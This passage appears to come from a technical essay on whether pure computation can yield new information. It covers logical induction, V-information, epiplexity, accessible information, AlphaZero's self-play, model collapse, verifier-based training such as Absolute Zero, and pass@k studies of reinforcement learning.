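*ARCHES*, a later paper, credits logical inductors with distinguishing computations they can't finish from random events, but points out that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a task needs or set an upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources could achieve. Such an estimate and limit would help us judge how far an AI system could get by thinking.

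*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) objects that a logical inductor relies on whichever methods have done well so far, whereas mathematicians often have a reason for an estimate. The prime number theorem explains why 1.7% is the right figure for a number near 10⁵⁰, but an inductor might reach the same figure from a track record alone. The paper is part of a project to formalise estimates based on arguments, which starts by presuming that two quantities are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise.

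*Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (2020) derives probabilities from a theorem prover with limited resources. Two sentences that mean the same thing can get different probabilities, because the prover may prove one and fail to prove the other. This describes real reasoners fairly well, but a trader could exploit them by buying bets on the cheaper of two equivalent sentences.

Logical induction was still a standard reference ten years later. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, mentions it in connection with FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove, within a time limit, that the other will cooperate too. FairBot can't act on a statement that is very likely but unproven, whereas a reasoner that assigns probabilities could.

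### Why the data processing inequality still holds

A reasoner who gains 5.8 bits without any new data doesn't break the data processing inequality, because the inequality is about probabilities over ways the world might be, and arithmetic is the same in all of them. The number 10⁵⁰ + 1 is composite in every possible world, so when the reasoner gives it a 1.7% chance of being prime, that 1.7% doesn't correspond to any way the world could be.

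*Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, reviews four ways to model reasoners like this. One adds impossible worlds, in which a contradiction may be true, to the possibilities the reasoner considers. In this model, the primality test eliminates impossible worlds and leaves the possible ones unchanged. The test reduces the reasoner's uncertainty, but it adds no information about who chose the number, or about anything else, beyond what the digits already contained.

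The Mercury example doesn't violate the inequality either, even though the calculation raised the probability of a contingent theory about gravity from 20% to 69%. The astronomer already had the observations and the equations. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have seen the connection immediately and made the same adjustment without Einstein's calculation. The inequality limits how much the observations can reveal about gravity, and before the calculation the astronomer had learned less from them than that limit allows.

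A logical inductor can be pure computation, even though it relies on a deductive process to supply theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing this process as a community of mathematicians who submit proofs to a database, which would be an outside source. But the theory only requires a program that lists theorems, and the inductor can run that program itself. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the same algorithm could also learn from external data if some of the sentences were about pixels in a webcam image.

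### Is resolving logical uncertainty a kind of discovery?

The case for calling it discovery is that it works like discovery for the reasoner. Before the test, the reasoner has a well-founded probability and can't tell which way it will move. Afterwards, the reasoner knows something new and should bet differently. An astronomer who points a telescope at an unexplored patch of sky is in much the same position.

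The obvious objection is that the uncertainty came from a defect in the reasoner, not from the number. An ideal reasoner would have given the right answer a probability of 1 from the start, so the test only corrects that defect.

Defenders can reply that every real reasoner has this defect. No program can give the right probability to every sentence of arithmetic, and neither can human minds if they are physical systems that a program could simulate. A standard that nobody could meet is of little use for deciding what someone already knows.

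This reply isn't enough by itself, because a defect that everyone shares is still a defect. Everyone forgets things, and we don't say that people discover a phone number when they remember it. But a person who remembers a number knew it before, whereas apparently nobody knew the factors of RSA-260 until Lu's software found them.

The objection would also rule out discoveries made by observation. Compared with an ideal observer who sees everything, an astronomer's ignorance of an unseen planet is also a defect, which the telescope only corrects. If finding the planet still counts as a discovery, finding the factors can't be disqualified just because an ideal reasoner would already know them. The two cases do differ, since someone locked in a room could find the factors but not the planet. That difference affects what a reasoner can discover without outside help, but finding the factors can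 still be a discovery.

However, the number of bits gained is a poor guide to how much a discovery matters. Learning that a random odd number near 10⁵⁰ is prime provides 5.8 bits, but no journal would publish the result. A mathematician who is already 99% sure of a famous conjecture would gain only 0.0145 bits from learning that it is true, about 400 times less, even if the proof took centuries to find.

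## Can the information that computation adds be measured?

How many bits a reasoner gains from a primality test depends on its starting guess as well as on the computation. A more general measure would specify what an observer can work out, then compare how well the best observer within those limits can predict something before and after the computation.

### Information that an observer can use

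Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of this kind, called predictive V-information. V is the set of prediction rules available to the observer. Each rule takes some data *X*, or no data at all, and returns probabilities for the quantity of interest, *Y*. If a rule gives probability *p* to the value that turns out to be correct, it scores −log₂ *p* bits, so a lower score is better. The observer's uncertainty, H_V, is the lowest average score of any rule in V. The usable information is the amount by which the data reduce it:

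I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records both results, and *Y* is whether they match. The record carries 1 bit of mutual information about *Y*. But if an observer can read only one of the two entries, the usable information is zero, because neither result alone helps predict whether the coins match. If someone then replaces the first entry with "same" or "different" and leaves the second unchanged, the observer can read the first entry and gain a full bit.

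This rewriting is reversible, since anyone with the new record can work out how the first coin landed. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that no reversible rewriting of the data is more useful than another to an observer who can use every function. Reversible rewriting can therefore help only observers who are limited in the functions they can use.

Decryption works the same way. Xu and colleagues consider encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. These messages and the public key together determine the originals, so the encrypted and original messages carry the same mutual information about the opponent's plans. But a reader who can only interpret ordinary language gets almost no usable information from the encrypted messages until they are decrypted.

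Unlike mutual information, V-information can also depend on which variable is used to predict the other. An observer limited to fast methods can easily calculate the product of two large primes, but can predict very little about the primes from their product, even though the product determines them.

Xu and colleagues show how to estimate V-information from samples. In practice, we can train one model with *X* as input and another without it, then compare their average scores. *X* can still mislead a model in individual cases, and for these *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure that can be negative.

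Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits the time needed to apply a rule but not the time needed to find it. For example, a rule that already contains the factors of RSA-896 can print them at once, so V could have included it long before anyone knew the factors. V-information also measures only how unpredictable something is, not how much an observer must learn to predict it.

### Structure and apparent randomness

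Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues proposed in January 2026, is the amount of structure that an observer with a given computing budget can learn from data. Its definition uses a two-part code for sending a dataset. The first part is a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and the second part uses those probabilities to identify the actual one. A dataset with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits to identify.

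Suppose the data are a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A program that treats heads and tails as equally likely is very short, but identifying the tosses takes another million bits. A slightly longer program, of perhaps 200 bits, can include the 90% figure, and identifying the tosses then takes only about 469,000 bits. If no other program gives a smaller total, the data contain 200 bits of structure and 469,000 bits of randomness.

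Epiplexity adds a time limit, *T*. Among the programs that run within *T*, we choose the program *P* that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))]

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and E is an average over the datasets that the source might produce. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, S_T. The second term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, H_T, or how random the data appear to an observer with that much time.

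A program may still store the factors of RSA-896, but one factor would add about 450 bits to its length. If the program must train a neural network before making predictions, the training also counts towards the time limit.

### Pseudorandom numbers

The time limit matters a lot for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a much longer string. If a generator is secure, no efficient program can distinguish its output from true coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage.

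Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits. There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, so the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy. An observer with unlimited time could try all the seeds, about 10⁷⁷ of them, and find the one that fits. For observers limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that an output of *n* bits satisfies

*n* − 2 − *n*ε < H_T ≤ *n* + *c*

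S_T ≤ *c* + *n*ε

where *c* is a constant and ε is the largest advantage that the generator allows such an observer. If ε is one in a trillion, then *n*ε is only a millionth of a bit. The output therefore looks like about a million bits of randomness, roughly 999,744 more than the seed had, with almost no structure. (Strictly, the theorem is about families of generators with longer and longer seeds, so these figures are an illustration.)

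H_T is high because any efficient program that predicted the output noticeably better than chance could be used to distinguish it from coin tosses. S_T is low because a very short program that treats all strings as equally likely already gives a total of about *n* bits. Randomness takes up nearly all of that total, leaving only a constant amount for structure.

These figures are averages over all possible seeds. Anyone who knows the seed can predict every bit with a short program that contains the seed and the generator.

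Cryptographers measured apparent randomness long before Finzi and colleagues did. *Computational relative entropy* (Meyer, Raza and colleagues, 2026) traces one approach to Andrew Yao, who asked how far data can be compressed when compression and decompression must both be efficient. In another approach, a source has at least *k* bits of pseudoentropy if no efficient program can distinguish it from a source with *k* bits of real entropy. By that definition, our generator's output has about a million bits of pseudoentropy. Finzi and colleagues mainly added a separate measure of structure, which matters here because a million random-looking bits would not count as a discovery.

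### Estimating structure from training curves

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. They count the bits needed to describe a network's training process rather than to store its weights. Storage size would exaggerate the structure, because a large network takes many bits to store even when it has barely trained and has learned little.

Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token (a small unit of data, such as a character) using the network's predictions, and both then train their networks on it. They repeat this for each token. The number of bits needed to send a token is the network's loss at that point, and the total encodes both the training data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the same data with the trained network gives an estimate of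 how much structure the network has learned. On a graph of loss during training, this estimate is the area between the curve and its final level.

Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there. The area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. If the loss takes only 1,000 tokens to make the same drop, the network has learned about 1,000 bits. If it never drops, the estimate is zero. Finzi and colleagues try networks of different sizes and amounts of training, and for each computing budget they use the combination with the shortest two-part code.

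The subtraction isn't rigorous, so they also use a second method, in which a student network learns from data generated by a teacher network. Each step adds to the code length by an amount that depends on how much the two networks' predictions differ. This gives an explicit code for the student with a known running time, but it typically takes two to ten times as long to calculate. Subtraction usually gives estimates several times higher, though the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a signal that takes little compute and that a network could be trained on directly.

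### Three simple rules

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata. An automaton of this kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules:

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
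- Under rule 30, each cell takes its left neighbour's value, but reverses it if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1.
- Under rule 54, a cell changes if at least one of its neighbours is 1.

The researchers gave transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict what the row would be 48 steps later. The starting row determines the later one, so by Shannon's measure the later row adds zero bits under all three rules. The researchers estimated structure and randomness for a dataset of 100 million tokens.

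Rule 15 produced little structure or apparent randomness. Its reversals cancel out after an even number of steps, so the row just shifts 48 places, and the networks learned this quickly. The networks made no progress on rule 30, so the estimate was maximal randomness and no structure. Rule 54 produced both structure and apparent randomness. It creates small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and the networks' predictions kept improving slowly as the networks used more computation.

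The result for rule 30 reflects the limits of the networks more than the difficulty of the problem. Following 64 cells for 48 steps takes only 3,072 updates, and a program of a few lines could predict every row perfectly in a fraction of a second. If the observer could be any program with that much time, the rows would have almost no apparent randomness. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that using one type of network introduces errors. They expect these to be minor in most cases, but here the choice of observer seems to determine the result.

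In another experiment, they trained networks to predict rule 54 over 64 steps, either directly or by writing out the row every four steps. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their measured structure grew as they learned more of the travelling patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the measured structure fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself and so didn't need to learn the patterns.

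### Reordered games and hidden inputs

The order of the data can also affect how much structure a network learns. Two quantities have the same total Shannon entropy whichever we learn first. But if a dataset lists two large primes and then their product, an efficient observer can predict the product. If the product comes first, the primes look largely random to that observer.

Finzi and colleagues used chess games from the website Lichess to test the effect of data order. They gave some networks the moves followed by the final position, and others the final position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is much harder. With enough computing power, the position-first order produced more apparent randomness and more structure, but this difference disappeared when computing power was low.

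Finzi and colleagues then trained both kinds of network further on two new tasks. The networks were about equally good at solving chess puzzles, but the position-first ones were significantly better at judging which side was ahead. The researchers suggest that the harder order forced the position-first networks to learn more about positions.

Hiding part of the input can have a similar effect. In one experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the networks. With five hidden cells there are 32 possible starting rows, and each part of the answer that the networks receive can rule some of them out. The networks eventually reached the best possible score, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the measured structure also grew.

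A second experiment used random sequences drawn from eight symbols. A table gave the probability that each symbol would follow each other symbol, and the network received all, some or none of the table. Measured structure was highest when the network received only some of it, because it had to learn both to use the probabilities it received and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence.

In both experiments, the program that generated the data started with the hidden values, so it never had to infer anything. Similarly, a crime novelist knows the culprit before writing the clues, but a reader who works out the culprit from those clues needs a skill that the novelist may not have used. This difference undermines the claim that a model can't learn anything more complex than the process that generated its data.

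### How much structure can computation add?

Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best time-limited model can be than the program that generated the data. They haven't proved this, but they do prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. This minimum growth is very slow, since going from a million bits to a trillion only doubles the logarithm, from about 20 to about 40. The proof gives no specific example of such a source. It relies on the assumption, shared by modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

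Estimates for real data are much larger. Finzi and colleagues combine their simpler method with published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a network's loss falls as it gets bigger and trains on more data. As computing power grows without limit, the estimated structure in a dataset of *D* tokens approaches

S = (β/(1 − β)) *D*₀ᵝ *D*¹⁻ᵝ

where β and *D*₀ describe how quickly more data reduce the loss. For text, β is 0.285 and *D*₀ is 1.49 billion tokens. After conversion to bits, a trillion tokens of text therefore contain about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes, which is about 3% of their total information. The formula gives only about 5 billion bits for a trillion tokens of small images.

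These figures are extrapolated from the behaviour of particular networks. If they are roughly right, there is a limit to how much structure such networks can extract from a fixed dataset, however much computation they use. Doubling the dataset would raise that limit by about 64%.

Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure is true of the world. A consistent encyclopedia of an imaginary country could have as much epiplexity as an encyclopedia of France. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "epiplexity" for two quantities: the time-limited measure described here and the mutual information between a system's internal state and its environment. Only the mutual information depends on whether the system has learned about its actual environment.

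High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues say that a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a given task. The chess networks' extra structure helped with one of the two new tasks but not the other.

### Accessible information

Zenil and colleagues instead keep Shannon's mutual information and ask how much of it a procedure with a limited computational budget *b* can extract. The accessible information is the most that the output of any procedure allowed under *b* can reveal about an unknown mechanism in the world. A bigger budget can never reduce this amount, but it can't raise it above the mutual information between the mechanism and the data.

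Their example is a list of *n* positions, all containing 0 except for one that contains a 1. The 1 is equally likely to be anywhere. Someone with the whole list has all the information needed to locate it, but may only have time to inspect *b* positions. The average information gained is

log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) log₂(*n* − *b*)

Finding the 1 among 1,024 positions gives 10 bits of information. Inspecting 512 positions gives a 50% chance of finding it and gaining all 10 bits. Otherwise, the 1 is in the other 512, which leaves 9 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. The average gain is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 bits. Inspecting 768 positions gives 8 bits on average, and inspecting 1,023 gives all 10, because the last position can be inferred.

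The calculation would be the same for searching 1,024 drawers in a warehouse, although opening a drawer is an observation. A search counts as pure computation only if the searcher already has the list.

The general definition also needs a restriction on what counts as an answer. Suppose the task is to factor 10,403 and a program prints 10,403 again. Its output has as much mutual information with the factors as the input, but the program hasn't found them. Zenil and colleagues therefore limit outputs to the kind of prediction or description that the task requires. Even this may not be enough, since a program could encode each product as a wrong pair of primes. V-information avoids the problem by scoring the probability given to the correct answer.

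Zenil and colleagues also ran an experiment with a fixed set of observations. They chose 48 targets from a collection of 11,250 simple rules that generate sequences of 0s and 1s, and revealed only the first 16 digits of each sequence. They then searched the collection, gradually allowing rules with longer descriptions. With the largest search budget, averaging over all the rules that fitted those 16 digits correctly predicted 74.8% of the next 64 digits. A small transformer trained on the same 16 digits was correct on 54.4%, little better than chance.

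This shows that more searching can improve predictions without new observations. But the comparison was unequal, because the search had a list of rules that included the correct one and the transformer had no such list. When several rules on the list fit the same 16 digits, no amount of computation could show for certain which one had produced them.

### Is information created or only made accessible?

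Xu and colleagues write that computation can create V-information "in violation of the data processing inequality". *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure, argues that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The two papers don't disagree about any calculation. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, so an increase in V-information isn't a counterexample to it.

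For V-information, "made accessible" seems the better description. Suppose V includes every rule that ignores the data and always gives the same probabilities. Then H_V(*Y*) equals the Shannon entropy of *Y*, and no rule that uses the data can reduce the uncertainty below the Shannon entropy of *Y* given the data. Processing the data first, for example by decrypting a message, can therefore raise the usable information as far as the mutual information between the original data and *Y*, but no further.

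The same limit applies to physics experiments. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich point out in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) that later analysis can't recover information a detector failed to capture. Computation can still reveal patterns in the recorded data that nobody had been able to see.

Epiplexity is harder to describe as access to something already there. Given the starting row, the later rows of rule 54 have no Shannon entropy, and a few lines of code can generate them. Yet a network may learn far more structure than that code contains, so the structure isn't part of a larger amount of Shannon information in the data.

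*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a model learns about market crises from a simulator. A model that receives only the simulated prices has a lot to learn, but it can have much less to learn if it also receives the simulator's code and has time to run it. Similarly, if an observer knows rule 54 but doesn't have time to run it for 48 steps, the travelling patterns are still worth learning.

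Those patterns follow from the rule, just as the factors of RSA-896 follow from its digits, so in that sense computation only reveals them. But it also creates something, in the sense that a program that can recognise the patterns and use them to make quick predictions doesn't exist until someone writes or trains it. The choice between "created" and "made accessible" seems to be mostly about words, since we would expect the same results from these experiments under either description.

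The words "accessible" and "created" can still mislead. "Accessible" makes the answer sound easy to reach, but finding the factors of RSA-260 took 4,900 GPU-days. "Created" can suggest that enough computation would eventually supply facts about the world that the data don't contain, which none of these measures supports.

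## Can an AI system learn from data it generates itself?

In most of the experiments on epiplexity, a short program generated the data and a separate network learned from them. A system can also generate its own training data, as DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero did with great success in 2017.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report that AlphaZero was given the rules, which it used to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score the result. The designers also matched the layout of its neural network to the board, scaled its random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and counted very long games as draws. AlphaZero had no human games, no opening book and no advice about what each piece is worth. The designers used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs,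 to generate the self-play games and 64 newer TPUs to train the network.

AlphaZero learned by repeating four steps:

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. At first these are no better than random.
2. A search program uses those outputs to try out 800 continuations, which gives it better move probabilities than the network's own.
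3. The program picks a move from the improved probabilities and carries on, playing both sides, until the game ends. The rules score the result as a win, a draw or a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's, and its estimate gets closer to the actual result.

The next games use the adjusted network, so each search starts from better guesses. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours.

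*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarises the full evaluation, in which the system won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against the champion program in shogi (Japanese chess), and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous self-taught player. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its network must have learned a great deal about which moves are worth examining. During training it had found the 12 openings most popular with human players.

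The knowledge in AlphaZero's weights came from the games it played against itself and the search it ran on each move. The rules, the training program and the random choices together determined every game, so an observer with unlimited computing power could have predicted them all, but the network couldn't. For a calibrated observer that can't work out a result in advance, a win, draw or loss carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Forty-four million results could therefore supply up to 70 million bits, or about 9 megabytes, and the search supplied more with every move. All of this information was about chess and the random choices, and AlphaZero had to do the computation to get it.

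### Why imitation alone can't improve a model

AlphaZero's network didn't learn by copying its own moves. It copied moves that a search had improved, and predicted results that the rules had decided. Zenil and colleagues give a short proof that plain copying would have got it nowhere. Let *Q* be the distribution of a model's outputs, and let a successor *R* train to predict them. The successor's average loss in bits is

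*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*)

where *H*(*Q*) is the entropy of the outputs and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *R* is from *Q*. Training can't change the first term. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when *R* equals *Q*, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of its predecessor.

If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a successor that is also right 60% of the time has an average loss of 0.97 bits on the model's answers. A successor that is right 90% of the time has a loss of 1.42 bits, because it fails to predict the first model's mistakes. Training on those answers would therefore push the better successor back towards 60%.

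Real training uses a finite number of samples, which makes things worse. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in *N* samples from the last one, expected diversity shrinks by a fraction 1/*N* per generation. With 100 samples, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰) and less than 1% after 500. With a million samples, diversity falls by only about 0.01% over 100 generations.

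Rare outputs disappear first. An output with a one-in-1,000 chance is missing from about 90% of samples of 100, and once one generation has lost it, no later generation can recover it. Eventually only one output remains. For our yes-or-no question, there is a 60% chance that the final model always gives the right answer and a 40% chance that it always gives the wrong one. The expected accuracy stays at 60% throughout.

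### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens in a real language model. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They gave it each passage of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process.

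Later models were worse at predicting the real articles. They produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church builders, the first model wrote about Revival architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

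In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models on simple children's stories, either replacing the dataset each time with the latest model's stories or adding those stories to everything collected so far. Predictions of the real stories got steadily worse when the data was replaced, but not when the new stories were added to it. Many people had taken model collapse to mean that AI-written text on the web would ruin future models, but they pointed out that most earlier experiments had thrown away the old data at every step.

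They also proved this for simple linear models. When new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, the *n*th generation adds only about 1/*n*² as much error as the first, so the total stays below about 1.65 times the first generation's error. If the synthetic dataset grows but the original data are gone, the error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically. In a test with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

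A year later, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers. Some researchers meant any loss of performance, others a loss that grows without limit, and others the disappearance of rare cases. Two groups disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. In Shumailov and colleagues' language experiment, the error rose at first and then levelled off, which counts as collapse under some definitions but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic assumptions, mainly that developers delete their old data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat.

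The share of real data can even shrink towards zero without causing collapse, if it shrinks slowly enough. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes real data with its own output in each generation. If the real share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, ignoring sampling noise. If the share is instead a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth and so on, about half of the error remains forever.

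Model collapse is therefore avoidable, and it doesn't show that AI systems can't learn from their own output. But keeping the original data only stops a model from getting worse. To improve, the model needs a way to tell its good outputs from its bad ones.

### What a verifier changes

Suppose a verifier discards the wrong answers from the model that is right 60% of the time. A successor trained only on the remaining answers will learn to be right every time. The proof about imitation still holds, but the successor is now imitating a better distribution of answers than the one its predecessor produces.

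Developers use the same idea in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a verifier marks each as right or wrong, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running a program. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the adjusted model attempts the next problems.

A common method scores each answer by how far its mark is from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem. AlphaZero largely avoided this difficulty because its opponent was always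 as weak as it was, and even two players choosing moves at random sometimes reach checkmate.

A verifier doesn't have to be perfect to help. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. When a verifier filtered that output, the final digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the digits degraded badly.

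However, Yi and colleagues prove for linear models that such a process ends up at the answer the verifier favours. Suppose a model is estimating a quantity whose true value is 10, and the verifier favours answers near 10.5. A model that starts at 12 will improve, but one that starts at 10.1 will get worse. A verifier can also be too narrow. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), organisations that filter synthetic data using only their own limited data can make the loss of diversity worse.

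### Absolute Zero and similar systems

AlphaZero's problems came from the game, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model invented its own, and the programming language Python served as the verifier. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of them from the other two.

For example, the model might propose a program that multiplies two whole numbers above 1, with 101 and 103 as the input. Python runs it and gets 10,403. This makes three kinds of problem possible:

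- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 10,403.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that works, which here means factoring 10,403.
- In induction, it sees several inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. Python then tests it on further examples that the model hasn't seen.

Before accepting a problem, Python checks that the program runs, uses no forbidden packages and gives the same output twice. The model then tries to solve the problem several times. It earns one reward for each correct solution and another for proposing problems of the right difficulty. The second reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Otherwise it equals the share of attempts that fail, so a problem the model solves one time in four earns 0.75.

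Zhao and colleagues supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and noted that the model could have managed without it. The model generated all the other problems. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 that had extra training in programming. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on standard coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on programs. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people.

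The name "Absolute Zero" is misleading, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, whereas AlphaZero's network started with random weights. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family and by about 13 for one with 14 billion, but by only 3.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion. Absolute Zero therefore shows that a model can improve without further human examples, but it doesn't show that the model could have reached the same level without any.

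Later systems vary what generates the problems and what checks the answers. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) treats training as a pursuit in which the problem-writer tries to set problems just beyond the solver's reach, and a program provides all the feedback. *INFUSER* (2026) points out that a program can check answers only in certain subjects, such as code and mathematics, and that a model relying entirely on its own answers may train on its own errors. It therefore writes problems from documents. An 8-billion-parameter problem-writer that trained alongside the solver did better on mathematics and coding than a fixed one four times its size. But the documents can contain facts that the model didn't have, so this method isn't pure computation.

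*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to images. The model writes several descriptions of an image, and a checker tests each description one claim at a time. In the paper's example, one description wrongly calls a mug blue and puts it on the wrong side of a book, so it passes only six of eight tests. The system keeps a description that passes all eight. Other methods for images reward the model when its outputs agree with each other, but the paper warns that such rewards can become less accurate as training goes on.

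### How far can a model get by checking its own work?

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared self-checking with a true verifier. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Alice says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be telling the truth, so she is a knave and Bob must be a knight. The researchers trained models on puzzles about two or three people, without giving them the solutions, and tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

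Each model wrote several answers and then judged each of them several times. The researchers kept only the answers on which the model's verdicts mostly agreed, and trained the model to prefer those it had judged correct. Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, solved 31.0% of the test puzzles before this training and 40.7% after one round. Repeating the process or moving from easy puzzles to harder ones raised its score to about 44% or 45%. When trained with the true solutions, the model scored 53.3%.

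A model can therefore improve without a separate verifier, as in Huang and colleagues' earlier experiments. This doesn't contradict the proof about imitation, because the model's verdicts change which outputs it learns from. Its improvement depends on how good those verdicts are. A 1-billion-parameter version improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. A 12-billion-parameter version, which could also revise its answers after criticism, reached 52.8%, nearly the 53.6% it reached with true solutions.

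The true solutions contained no information that the puzzles lacked. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, which a short program could find by trying every combination of knights and knaves. For eight people, there are only 256 combinations. The smaller models fell short because they couldn't reliably do this computation, not because they needed more data.

### Does training add abilities or only bring them out?

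Perhaps reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers that it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@*k*. A model passes a problem if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of passing is

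1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

so a model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of passing in 256 attempts.

This measure can reverse the ranking of two models. On a test with two problems, a base model, which hasn't yet had reinforcement learning, might solve each problem 5% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 80% of the time and the second never. Its average score with one attempt would rise from 5% to 40%, but its score with 256 attempts would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

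Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models' correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read a base model's solutions to the 25 hardest questions it had solved on another test, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. The base models also gave substantial probability to the reasoning that the trained models used. Training on a stronger model's solutions, in contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

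The trained models had lost some of their rare solutions, much as models do when trained on their own unchecked output. A verifier keeps wrong answers from accumulating, but it doesn't preserve every way of reaching a correct one.

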